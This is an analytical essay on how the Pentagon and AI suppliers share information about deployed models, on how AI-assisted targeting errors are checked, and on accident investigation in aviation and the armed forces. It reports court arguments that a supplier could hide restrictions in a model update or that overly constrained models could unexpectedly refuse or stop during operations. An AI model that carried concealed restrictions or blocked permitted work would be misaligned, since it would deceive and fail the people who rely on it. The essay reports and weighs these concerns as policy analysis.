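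In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, including those with other suppliers. Sullivan notes that Google and xAI had received contracts in 2025 similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The clause covers what the Pentagon may do with a model, not what the supplier may see. A company could accept it and see as much as OpenAI describes, or as little as Anthropic did. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies.

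### The case against letting suppliers reach in

The Pentagon objects that a supplier involved in operations could interfere with them. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

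The fear of live interference did not hold up well. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility, no control and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. In mid-March Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They were now worried that Anthropic would deliver an updated model with hidden restrictions.

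This second argument is stronger, because the Pentagon will certainly want new versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said AI would be totally different in three months. He and Judge Neomi Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque, which is true of other AI models too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that both judges seemed to think AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor could justify the decision.

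The two courts ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic under a statute about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to think Anthropic would do this, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

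Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

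Neither ruling settles how much a supplier should be able to see. The Pentagon's argument is much weaker against letting a supplier see how its model performs than against letting it change the model. The Pentagon could send Anthropic the risk scores, or a monthly list of wrong answers, without giving the company any way to stop a model. This would still carry a security risk, because prompts can reveal military plans and a supplier's staff or computers could leak them. But sharing secrets with contractors usually carries this risk, and the Pentagon already handles it with clearances.

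Repairing a model requires the power to change it. A company that retrains a model to stop it confusing two towns could also train it to refuse certain missions, and the Pentagon might not be able to tell by inspecting the new model. The Pentagon's main protection is to test each version before use. Lin noted that the government's records contained no explanation of why those tests would be insufficient. If the Pentagon thinks the tests could miss a hidden restriction, it should also expect them to miss some accidental faults. These may be easier to find, since nobody has tried to hide them, but the Pentagon would still have good reason to watch closely how a model performs in service.

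OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon can tolerate a supplier's presence inside a classified service when it trusts the supplier and likes the contract. A company that runs and updates its own classifiers there has more of a presence than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. If OpenAI's classifiers can block an answer, they could block one during an operation, which is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic.

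The dispute may also make suppliers less willing to ask questions. The government's records do not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking if Claude could do the job, if the operation was legal or if it was moral. Anyone trying to find out how a model performs in the field would naturally ask whether it could do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, but Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for distrust. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier in that position might decide it is safer not to ask how its product is performing.

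### When nobody knows whether the machine was right

Even a developer that could read every prompt and answer would often lack the information needed to tell whether the answers were correct. Some military tasks readily provide that information. If a program predicts that an engine part is worn out, a mechanic can remove it and check. When one drone boat hits another, everyone can see that something went wrong.

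Strikes often provide no such evidence, because the attacker may never learn who was in the building. Targets that the program misses are also hard to check. If it marks a real command post as an ordinary house, nobody attacks the building and probably nobody investigates it.

Armed forces can compare the program's answers with those of human analysts, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy. If both rely on the same blurred video, they may make the same mistake. The comparison is even less useful if analysts see the program's answer first and then expect to find the same thing. Armed forces could reduce this problem by having some analysts judge the video without seeing the program's answer. They could do this in secret, and any disagreements would at least show which cases needed a closer look.

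Investigators can sometimes discover that attackers misidentified a target. The research that Sullivan cites on civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 classed half of the incidents as misidentifications, so somebody must eventually have learned that those targets were not what the attackers had thought. But the research could include only incidents that somebody had recognised as harming civilians. It would miss a farmer whom soldiers killed and recorded as a fighter, as well as bystanders whom nobody found under the rubble. The true share of misidentifications could therefore be higher or lower than half.

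The figure also cannot show whether AI identifies targets better or worse than people do. It is the share of harmful incidents that involved misidentification, and the comparison would require the share of all identifications that were wrong. Even if an air force had a very low error rate, misidentification could still account for half of the civilian harm it caused.

The dispute over Israel's targeting programs in Gaza involves both secrecy and missing ground truth. According to Sullivan, programs such as Lavender and Habsora, also known as the Gospel, helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Commentators have questioned whether those identifications were valid. Sullivan writes that the programs' actual performance is unknown and impossible for outsiders to determine. If Israel opened its files, they might show how it had tested the programs and which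 mistakes its analysts had caught, but not necessarily who was in each building.

The increase in the number of targets makes checking harder. If one investigator needed two days to check a target, 50 targets a year would take 100 days of work. At 100 targets a day, the military would need 200 investigators working every day to keep up. However, it could estimate the error rate from a random sample rather than checking every target. If investigators checked 400 targets at random and found 40 mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 7% and 13%.

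That estimate works only if they can find out the truth in nearly every case. Suppose they found 40 mistakes but could not resolve another 150 of the 400 cases. The sample would then contain between 40 and 190 mistakes, or 10% to 48%. Checking more targets would not narrow this range if the same proportion of cases remained unresolved. The military would need better evidence about each case, such as interviews with witnesses or information from aid groups.

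Sullivan points out that a program could identify only lawful targets and still lead to many more civilian deaths. The law requires a military to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so a military that finds more targets can lawfully do more harm in total. An evaluation that checked only whether each target was genuine would miss this.

The same questions apply to American systems in the war with Iran. Sullivan writes that the US military reportedly used Claude when it started operations there, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. That statement doesn't establish what part AI played in a particular strike, because a person may approve a target that a program chose and described.

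An inquiry into whether AI contributed to a mistaken strike would first have to establish whether a program had proposed the target or only summarised reports about it. It would also need to know which version was running, what information the program had received, and whether the person who approved the strike had any evidence from another source. The Pentagon and its contractors could keep records of most of this, but a developer in Anthropic's position would have none, and would learn that its model had contributed only if the Pentagon told it.

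## How civil aviation turns accidents and near misses into fixes

After an airliner crashes, investigators usually have the kind of records that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would need. Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as altitude and speed. Both can survive a crash. The investigators do not work for the regulator and cannot punish anyone. They publish what they find, and the regulator can then order every operator of the same type of aircraft to make a change. Part of this system dates from a crash in 1974, six weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar one.

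### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 diverted from Washington's National Airport to Dulles because of strong crosswinds. They were 44 miles out when a controller cleared them for the approach without giving an altitude. They took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, although that altitude was safe only closer to the airport. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided the clearance allowed him to go lower. The plane hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

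The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, used the recorders to narrow down the cause. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the recorded altitudes agreed with other data from the plane, so the altimeters had worked. On the voice recording, the crew discussed the chart and settled on 1,800 feet. The investigators could therefore stop looking for a broken part and ask why trained pilots had thought the altitude was safe.

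Investigators concluded that pilots and controllers had different ideas about who was responsible for keeping the plane above the hills. Pilots had become used to radar controllers setting their altitude. This captain apparently assumed that a controller would not clear him without an altitude limit unless the way down was free of obstacles. The Board blamed unclear procedures, although it also thought he should have seen the danger from the chart. It criticised the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had known about the confusion for several years. The FAA had sent controllers a notice about the confusion in December 1970 but cancelled it the following June.

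In October 1974, a crew from another airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. The crew reported the mistake through a programme the airline had started earlier that year, which let pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment.

After the report, the airline's representative contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar. The airline also went over the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly, so it decided not to recommend anything to the FAA. It did send a notice to its own crews, though not to TWA's, telling them that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own.

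Nobody had classified the incident, and the airline had no obvious reason to hide it. But the airline treated it as one crew's misreading, and no organisation was collecting such reports from all the airlines to look for a pattern. Witnesses also told the NTSB that some people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The notice might not have saved Flight 514, whose captain misread a chart in front of him, but it dealt with the exact words that misled him. The case is a caution for judging military failures, because a lesson can stay inside one organisation even without a secrecy rule.

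The Board sent the FAA 14 recommendations. Some of the most important changes came before the Board's report, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. The FAA required every US air carrier to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. It also told controllers to include altitude limits in clearances of this kind, and it rewrote the rules on what pilots must do after receiving one.

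The warning device measured the distance straight down, so it gave pilots little time if the ground ahead rose steeply. In 1997 Honeywell released a version that compared the plane's satellite position with a terrain map. The company counted 20 airliners that the new version saved from disaster in its first five years.

### Investigators who cannot punish

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating accidents. According to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from ICAO (the UN's civil aviation agency), the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The airline's home country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each send a representative. A country that lost many citizens may send an expert, who can visit the scene and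 see the facts that the lead country releases.

The country leading the investigation is supposed to produce a preliminary report, which it may keep confidential, within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt has more reason to admit it to someone who cannot fine him. The safety privilege in military investigations is based on the same idea.

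The investigators' independence from the regulator matters too. If the FAA had investigated Flight 514, its staff would have had to decide whether their own agency had been too slow. But independent investigators can only recommend changes. The regulator decides whether to issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates a given type of aircraft. Regulators elsewhere usually adopt the directives of the country where the aircraft was designed, so one order can reach fleets worldwide.

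Accidents are now rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Yet IATA found that governments had completed investigations of only 63% of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026) identifies criminal and other court proceedings as the most common source of delay, because some countries make safety investigators wait for prosecutors or restrict their access to evidence.

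ICAO changed Annex 13 in March 2026 to deal with investigations that governments had halted or handed over to other organisations. The new rules make clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. They apply from November 2028, and a country that ignores them faces no penalty.

### How a near miss reaches other pilots

The FAA began inviting reports of hazards five months after Flight 514 crashed. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting hazards to an agency that could suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised this and asked NASA to act as a third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

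Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, including flight attendants and drone operators. A strip at the top of the form has the person's name and address. Two analysts screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a hazard that the reporter mentions only in passing. NASA then removes anything that could identify the reporter, sends back the strip as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It puts selected reports into a public database but does not check whether they are true.

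The strip is useful if the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the person lacks the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
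- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These terms give people who have just made a mistake the strongest reason to file, so the reports probably over-represent errors that the FAA could punish. They are a poor guide to how often each kind of error happens.

When analysts see a hazard, they remove the reporter's identity and send an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. They send an alert bulletin for urgent problems and a "for your information" notice for others, and they discuss some of the problems with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA cannot order anyone to act. In 2023 it told Los Angeles airport about confusing taxiway markings, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge. In another notice, NASA reported that two charts gave conflicting information about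 a holding pattern, and the FAA arranged a correction.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, and the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, it received fewer than usual, with 8,846 reports, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. Only five of those alerts concerned aircraft or their equipment, while 13 concerned airports.

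Most reports therefore do not lead to an alert, but researchers can still look for patterns in them. NASA says the system strongly influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

### Compulsory reports in Europe

The American system relies on voluntary reports, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes many reports compulsory and protects the people who file them. Captains, controllers, aircraft designers, maintenance staff and ground handlers must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, such as near collisions and structural defects. Employers and governments must also run systems for voluntary reports of other hazards.

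| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A worker reports an event, usually to the employer | 72 hours after learning of it |
| The employer tells the authority | 72 hours after learning of it |
| If the employer finds a risk, it sends the authority any early results and planned fix | 30 days after the worker's report |
| The employer sends its final analysis, where required | Normally within three months of the worker's report |
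| A national authority copies the report to a shared European database | 30 days after entering it in the national database |

The authority must also monitor what the employer does and step in if the fix is inadequate. NASA has no such power over the organisations it alerts.

Employers must not penalise staff for what a report contains. Governments must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. People lose these protections if they committed wilful misconduct or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. European officials call this balance a "just culture".

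Aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU can search the shared database online. Airlines, manufacturers and researchers have to request particular information and may not pass it on without permission. The public gets only yearly reviews with combined figures and any anonymised reports that governments choose to publish.

Even in civil aviation, some secrecy helps people learn, because it makes them more willing to report. Most importantly, the people who can fix a fault need to hear about it. Under EU rules, an authority that notices a problem of interest to other countries must forward the information to them as soon as possible. US law on weapons testing has no equivalent duty to warn the managers of similar programmes.

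### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, less than five months apart, are a hard test for this system. Boeing had given the aircraft new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) explains that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high.

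On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*, data from the flight recorder showed the pilots struggling while an automatic system kept pushing the nose down. As at Dulles in 1974, an earlier crew had met the same problem and survived. The pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had switched the system off, flown on manually and reported the problem.

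Several stages worked well. Searchers recovered the recorder, American investigators joined the Indonesian ones in Jakarta, and warnings went out quickly. Within a month Boeing had sent operators two updates. Fortune (2018) reports that these included reminders that emergency procedures for such situations already existed. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive nine days after the crash, telling operators to add instructions to their flight manuals.

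But the warnings left the software unchanged, and the MAX kept flying with pilots expected to recognise the problem and respond in time. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after MCAS again pushed the nose down, killing 157 people (AirInsight, 2019). Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after this crash.

Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) published its final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), in October, just within the 12-month limit but seven months after the second crash. A good final report can therefore arrive too late to prevent another crash, and regulators' decisions in the first weeks may matter more.

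Missing information played a large part in the first crash. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that investigators found design errors and a lack of information about how to deal with failures in one of the control systems. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that manuals and training materials for US airlines lacked information about it as a result. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots the next year. The information the company concealed was not classified.

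The investigators also concluded that Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the earlier faults, and they found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

Withheld information explains less of the second crash than of the first. By then Boeing and the FAA knew that MCAS could push the nose down when it should not, and operators had received the warnings. The main failure was judging that pilots could cope until Boeing changed the software. An armed force that kept no secrets could make the same kind of mistake.

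### Conditions that armed forces may lack

Airlines around the world fly many of the same aircraft types, so a fault that one airline finds usually concerns others. A military drone may have only one user, or each service may fit it with different sensors and software, so a fix for one version may be useless for another.

Airlines also fly enough to expose rare faults. If every airliner had a fault that endangered one flight in a million, it would endanger about 39 flights a year at 2025 traffic levels. An air force that flew a drone 10,000 times a year would encounter such a fault once a century on average. It would do better to look for the fault in simulations or ask other users of the same parts and software about it.

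Airlines have a commercial interest in each other's safety, because a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. They share lessons on subjects such as false satellite signals at a yearly IATA meeting, and about 5,700 safety professionals use IATA's online platform. Arms companies, by contrast, sell to a few governments and may win the next contract if a rival's weapon fails. The difference is one of degree, since Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, and rival drone boat makers agreed to share safety lessons after the Navy's accidents.

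Civil investigators can also publish without giving much help to an enemy. Anyone can read how the pilots of Flight 514 came to fly into a mountain, and that knowledge is mainly useful for preventing similar crashes. If an army published a report showing that its drones get lost without a satellite signal, an enemy could start jamming the signal the next day.

Civil aviation also has trouble with this when security is at stake. The EU denies airlines and manufacturers direct access to its accident and incident database, citing security. Stovold and colleagues write that crashes in conflict zones, suspected attacks, and cases involving intelligence or defence make up a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report.

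## How armed forces investigate accidents and who sees the results

Armed forces, like civil authorities, investigate crashes to prevent further ones, but they must also decide whom to discipline and consider what an enemy could learn from the findings. The United States therefore investigates most serious crashes twice. The first investigation is meant to prevent another accident, and the military does not release most of its conclusions. The second produces a public report and gathers evidence for courts and disciplinary boards.

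The Pentagon requires every service to conduct two kinds of investigation, which the Air Force calls safety investigations and accident investigations. The Air Force's rules for both are public and apply to drones as well as crewed aircraft.

### Two investigations of one crash

A safety board is the first to investigate a serious crash. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes the process in a command with about 1,050 aircraft, including MQ-9 and RQ-4 drones. The board meets within days of the crash and has about 30 days to finish. Its members spend about a week gathering data at the site and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks working out findings and recommendations. They then brief the command, which can accept the report or send them back to investigate further.

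The board can move quickly partly because it doesn't have to prove its conclusions to a court's standard. It can also promise a witness confidentiality. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) bars the Air Force from using a confidential statement to discipline anyone, deny a promotion or settle a claim for damages. A witness who lies loses this protection for the whole statement. The protection, called the safety privilege, also covers the board's analysis, findings and recommendations. A member of the Air Force who breaches it commits an offence under military law.

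The accident board starts only after the safety board has handed over its factual material and released its witnesses. It does not get the privileged part of the safety report. The Air Force normally removes any member who sees any of it, but may make an exception for the legal adviser or the recorder.

| | Safety investigation | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing another accident | A public account, and evidence for claims, lawsuits and discipline |
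| Confidential testimony | Yes, in some kinds of accident | No |
| Conclusions about the cause | Yes, but privileged | Yes for aircraft, normally not for ground accidents |
| Main readers | Military safety staff | Families, Congress, the press and the public |

The two boards can therefore disagree about the cause of a crash without either being careless. If a mechanic tells the safety board in confidence that he skipped an inspection, the accident board has to find this out for itself or write its report without it. The safety board's recommendations are also privileged, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the Air Force followed them.

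### What the public can read

The public can read much about American military accidents. Air Combat Command publishes its accident board reports. The Department of the Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) normally requires such a board when an accident kills someone or destroys an aircraft, expressly including remotely piloted aircraft. It also requires one for smaller accidents that will probably interest Congress or the media. The family of anyone who died receives the report and a personal briefing.

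The exceptions matter for autonomous weapons. A commander can skip the accident board for a destroyed drone if there is no safety investigation and only government property was damaged, but must first consider whether the public will take an interest. The rules also exempt losses to enemy action, suspected friendly fire and damage that the Air Force expected in a test. These cases may still require another kind of legal investigation, but there may be no public report of the usual kind if a drone disappears over a battlefield or fires on its own side.

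The system is less suited to investigating accidents with ground robots than with drones. A ground accident board normally reports what happened but not why, unless Air Force lawyers authorise it to explain the cause. Safety investigators also cannot normally promise confidentiality in ground accidents, though senior safety officials can allow it when a complex system is involved and a critical witness will not talk otherwise. If an autonomous truck hit a guard at an air base, the Air Force could get less candid testimony than after a drone crash, and the public could be given no official cause.

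### What candour costs

The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) justifies the privilege to Air Force mechanics on the grounds that people speak more frankly when they don't have to fear punishment. Civil investigators have the same reason for not assigning blame.

The Air Force can make the same promise to companies that designed, built or maintained the equipment. This may matter more as weapons come to depend on software. The developer may be the only party that understands why a program turned a drone the wrong way, and its lawyers may not want it to explain this in a document that claimants can use.

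It is plausible that promising confidentiality makes witnesses more candid, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the admissions they would otherwise have withheld. The Air Force does not think every witness needs the promise, and it lets investigators offer it only to people who seem reluctant to cooperate.

The most candid findings are shared least widely. Safety staff within the Air Force can read the privileged report, but other officials need a reason related to preventing accidents and normally have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The other services can request it through their safety centres. A manufacturer can see as much as it needs to correct a defect, but not the confidential statements, and it may not show the material to its lawyers or press office. The Air Force does not release privileged material under the Freedom of Information Act. After 30 years,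 its safety centre may release the findings without the analysis or recommendations.

The Air Force's main way to share what it learns without releasing protected details is a sanitised lesson, which describes the failure and its fix. A safety office removes the confidential statements, names, date, place, serial number and anything else that identifies the accident. The remaining text is no longer privileged and can circulate within the Air Force, although not necessarily outside it.

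Sanitising accident reports works best when there are many similar accidents. If mechanics have damaged dozens of engines in the same way, a safety office can describe the mistake without revealing who made it. According to the Air Force's instruction, some accidents are too well known or too unusual to sanitise. Crashes of a new autonomous aircraft will probably present this problem, since there may be only a few of the aircraft and everyone in the programme will know which one crashed.

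### Three motives for withholding a report

A government may withhold an accident report to protect secrets, protect candour or avoid blame. These motives should lead to different cuts. To protect secrets, officials need to remove only the passages that would help an enemy. To protect candour, they can publish every technical detail as long as they hold back testimony and, perhaps, the investigators' deliberations. To avoid blame, they have to hide the mistakes themselves, which are usually what other people most need to know.

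The motives are often mixed, and officials have little reason to admit to the third. The best-known American dispute over a withheld accident report involved all three.

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

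The government first refused on the general ground that Air Force regulations protected accident reports from disclosure. The Secretary of the Air Force later added a claim about national security. The Air Force's top lawyer supported this claim with an affidavit, which the Department of Justice's *Herring v. United States*, a 2006 brief, quotes at length. The lawyer argued that releasing the report would hamper national security and the development of secret equipment. He also made the argument for candour, that releasing the witnesses' statements would discourage "uninhibited admissions" in future investigations.

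The trial judge ordered the government to let him read the documents privately. It refused, so he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him, but the Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) overturned the judgment and set out how the state secrets privilege works:

- Only the government can claim it, and the head of the department concerned must do so formally after considering the matter personally.
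- The judge must decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.
- The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege.

A judge may accept the claim without reading the document, as the Supreme Court did in this case. It reasoned that a report on a plane testing secret electronics would probably mention the electronics. It also thought the widows could have proved their case by questioning the surviving crew, whom the Air Force had offered as witnesses. The Court noted that nothing suggested the secret equipment had caused the crash. The widows later settled for $170,000.

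### What the B-29 report contained

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judith Loether, a daughter of one of the engineers, came across it on the internet in February 2000. She later told a House subcommittee how her father's death had led to the case (*Statement of Judith Loether*, 2008). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the documents mention "secret electronic gear" without giving details and otherwise describe the negligence of mechanics, the crew and the base commander behind the accident (*Court Rejects Fraud Claim in 1953 State Secrets Ruling*).

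The families argued that the government had deceived the courts. Louis Fisher, who has written a book on the case, agrees, and told the Senate that the executive branch had made misrepresentations (Fisher, 2008). In *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse*, published by Nieman Watchdog, he points out that the Secretary mentioned both the secret equipment and the report in his statement but never clearly said that the report discussed the equipment.

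The government replied that even the limited details in the report could have helped the Soviet Union. The details revealed which squadron was running the project, and that it needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. The government argued that these clues could have exposed Banshee, a project to develop a pilotless guided missile. The report also described technical changes the Air Force had required to fix engine trouble in the B-29, a military aircraft with weaknesses an enemy might exploit.

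In *Herring v. US* (2005), the Third Circuit rejected the families' claim because they had not shown perjury. The court read the Secretary's statement as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board, which meant the statement could be true. The court was ruling on fraud, which is hard to prove, and did not establish that the Air Force had needed to withhold the whole report.

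The evidence is strongest for protecting candour as a motive for withholding the report. The government had already refused to release it when it first mentioned secrets. In the Supreme Court, the government mainly argued that departments could withhold documents in the public interest, citing the need for frank accident investigations. The Court did not rule on that argument in 1953, but according to the Department of Justice, the Court recognised a privilege for military accident reports in 1984.

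The mission was secret, which was a legitimate concern, but that hardly explains why the Air Force did not cut a few lines and release the rest of the report. The negligence gave officials a reason to avoid blame, but there is no direct evidence that they acted on it. Their offer to let the survivors testify counts against it, since someone determined to hide the mistakes would not have wanted the crew to answer questions about what caused the crash.

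The case is better evidence that secrecy weakens outside pressure than that it stops a military from learning. The Air Force had the report all along, so withholding it from the widows did not stop its staff from fixing the engines. The government later wrote that it knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires had been classified. But no judge examined whether the Air Force had done enough about a danger it already knew about, and because the case was settled, nobody had to answer that question at trial.

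### The Osprey

The V-22 Osprey shows how information can fail to pass between people who are all entitled to it. The Osprey is a crewed aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like a plane. It is not autonomous, but three services fly it, so each can learn from the others' accidents. In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, and Naval Air Systems Command, which is responsible for buying and maintaining the Navy's aircraft, both published reviews of the Osprey on 12 December 2025. By then, four Osprey crashes since 2022 had killed 20 service members. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports 18 serious accidents outside combat in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. The GAO director responsible for the work gives the accident rates per 100,000 flight hours in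 testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky 2026).

| | 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 | 62% |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 | 75% |

The joint office that manages the Osprey had already recorded many of the dangers. Since 2010 it had assessed 79 risks in the aircraft and its systems, and by June 2025 it had closed 45 of them. Six of the remaining 34 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the programme had accepted. The other 28 had been unresolved for a median of about nine years, and 17 of them for between six and 14 years.

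Newsday (2025) reports that the Navy's own review found the Osprey had the second-highest number of catastrophic risks in naval aviation. These risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft. The Air Current quotes the review's conclusion that officials often identified risks without actively working to close them. NAVAIR (2025) nevertheless reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under established controls.

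Officials told GAO that the delays occurred because the engineering was difficult, funding priorities shifted, and it was hard to take aircraft out of service for improvements. These reasons have little to do with secrecy. But officials also described poor communication between the joint office and the units flying the Osprey, which may have contributed to a fatal crash.

In November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing all eight people on board. The accident investigation found that the joint office had not passed on the findings of earlier risk assessments of the proprotor gearbox, which helps drive the rotors. Moldafsky told Congress that this had limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training. This does not show that a warning would have saved the crew, but what one office knew about the danger did not reach the people exposed to it.

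GAO found that information sharing was generally poor. The services and the joint office did not routinely send hazard and accident reports to Osprey units in other services, and they held no joint conference on flying the aircraft and handling emergencies between 2020 and 2025. When one service changed its procedures for safety reasons, the others did not readily hear about it. GAO also found problems with maintenance data for hundreds of parts that the different versions of the aircraft share.

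Some of the difficulty seems to come from the rules on accident investigations. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) quotes officers who spoke to GAO. A Marine officer said they relied on "underground" information from the other services. An Air Force officer said they depended on friends in other units, because lawyers could get involved in accident investigations and delay the release of data. A Navy officer said requests to the Air Force had to go through both services' safety centres.

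The Air Force prescribes roughly that route for privileged reports. It protects candour and is a reasonable way to answer a request, but it causes delay. It also does little for units that have never heard of the problem, because a pilot has to know that there is something to ask for.

The privilege is a less convincing explanation for the missing gearbox warning. Air Force rules allow joint programme offices to share privileged information, without asking permission, with people elsewhere in the Pentagon who work on the same programme. The office belongs to the Navy's aviation command, which may have had other constraints. But GAO's main criticism was that nobody had a clear duty to send the information out. The evidence suggests neglect and divided responsibility more than any of the three motives for withholding.

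The Navy seems somewhat reluctant to say who faced consequences for accidents. Its aviation command did not respond when reporters asked whether it had held anyone accountable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Discussing a different set of accidents, a senior Navy official said he did not think the service was obliged to make such actions public. The Navy has been more open about what went wrong. It published a review that laid much of the responsibility on its own programme office, which suggests that it was not mainly trying to hide mistakes.

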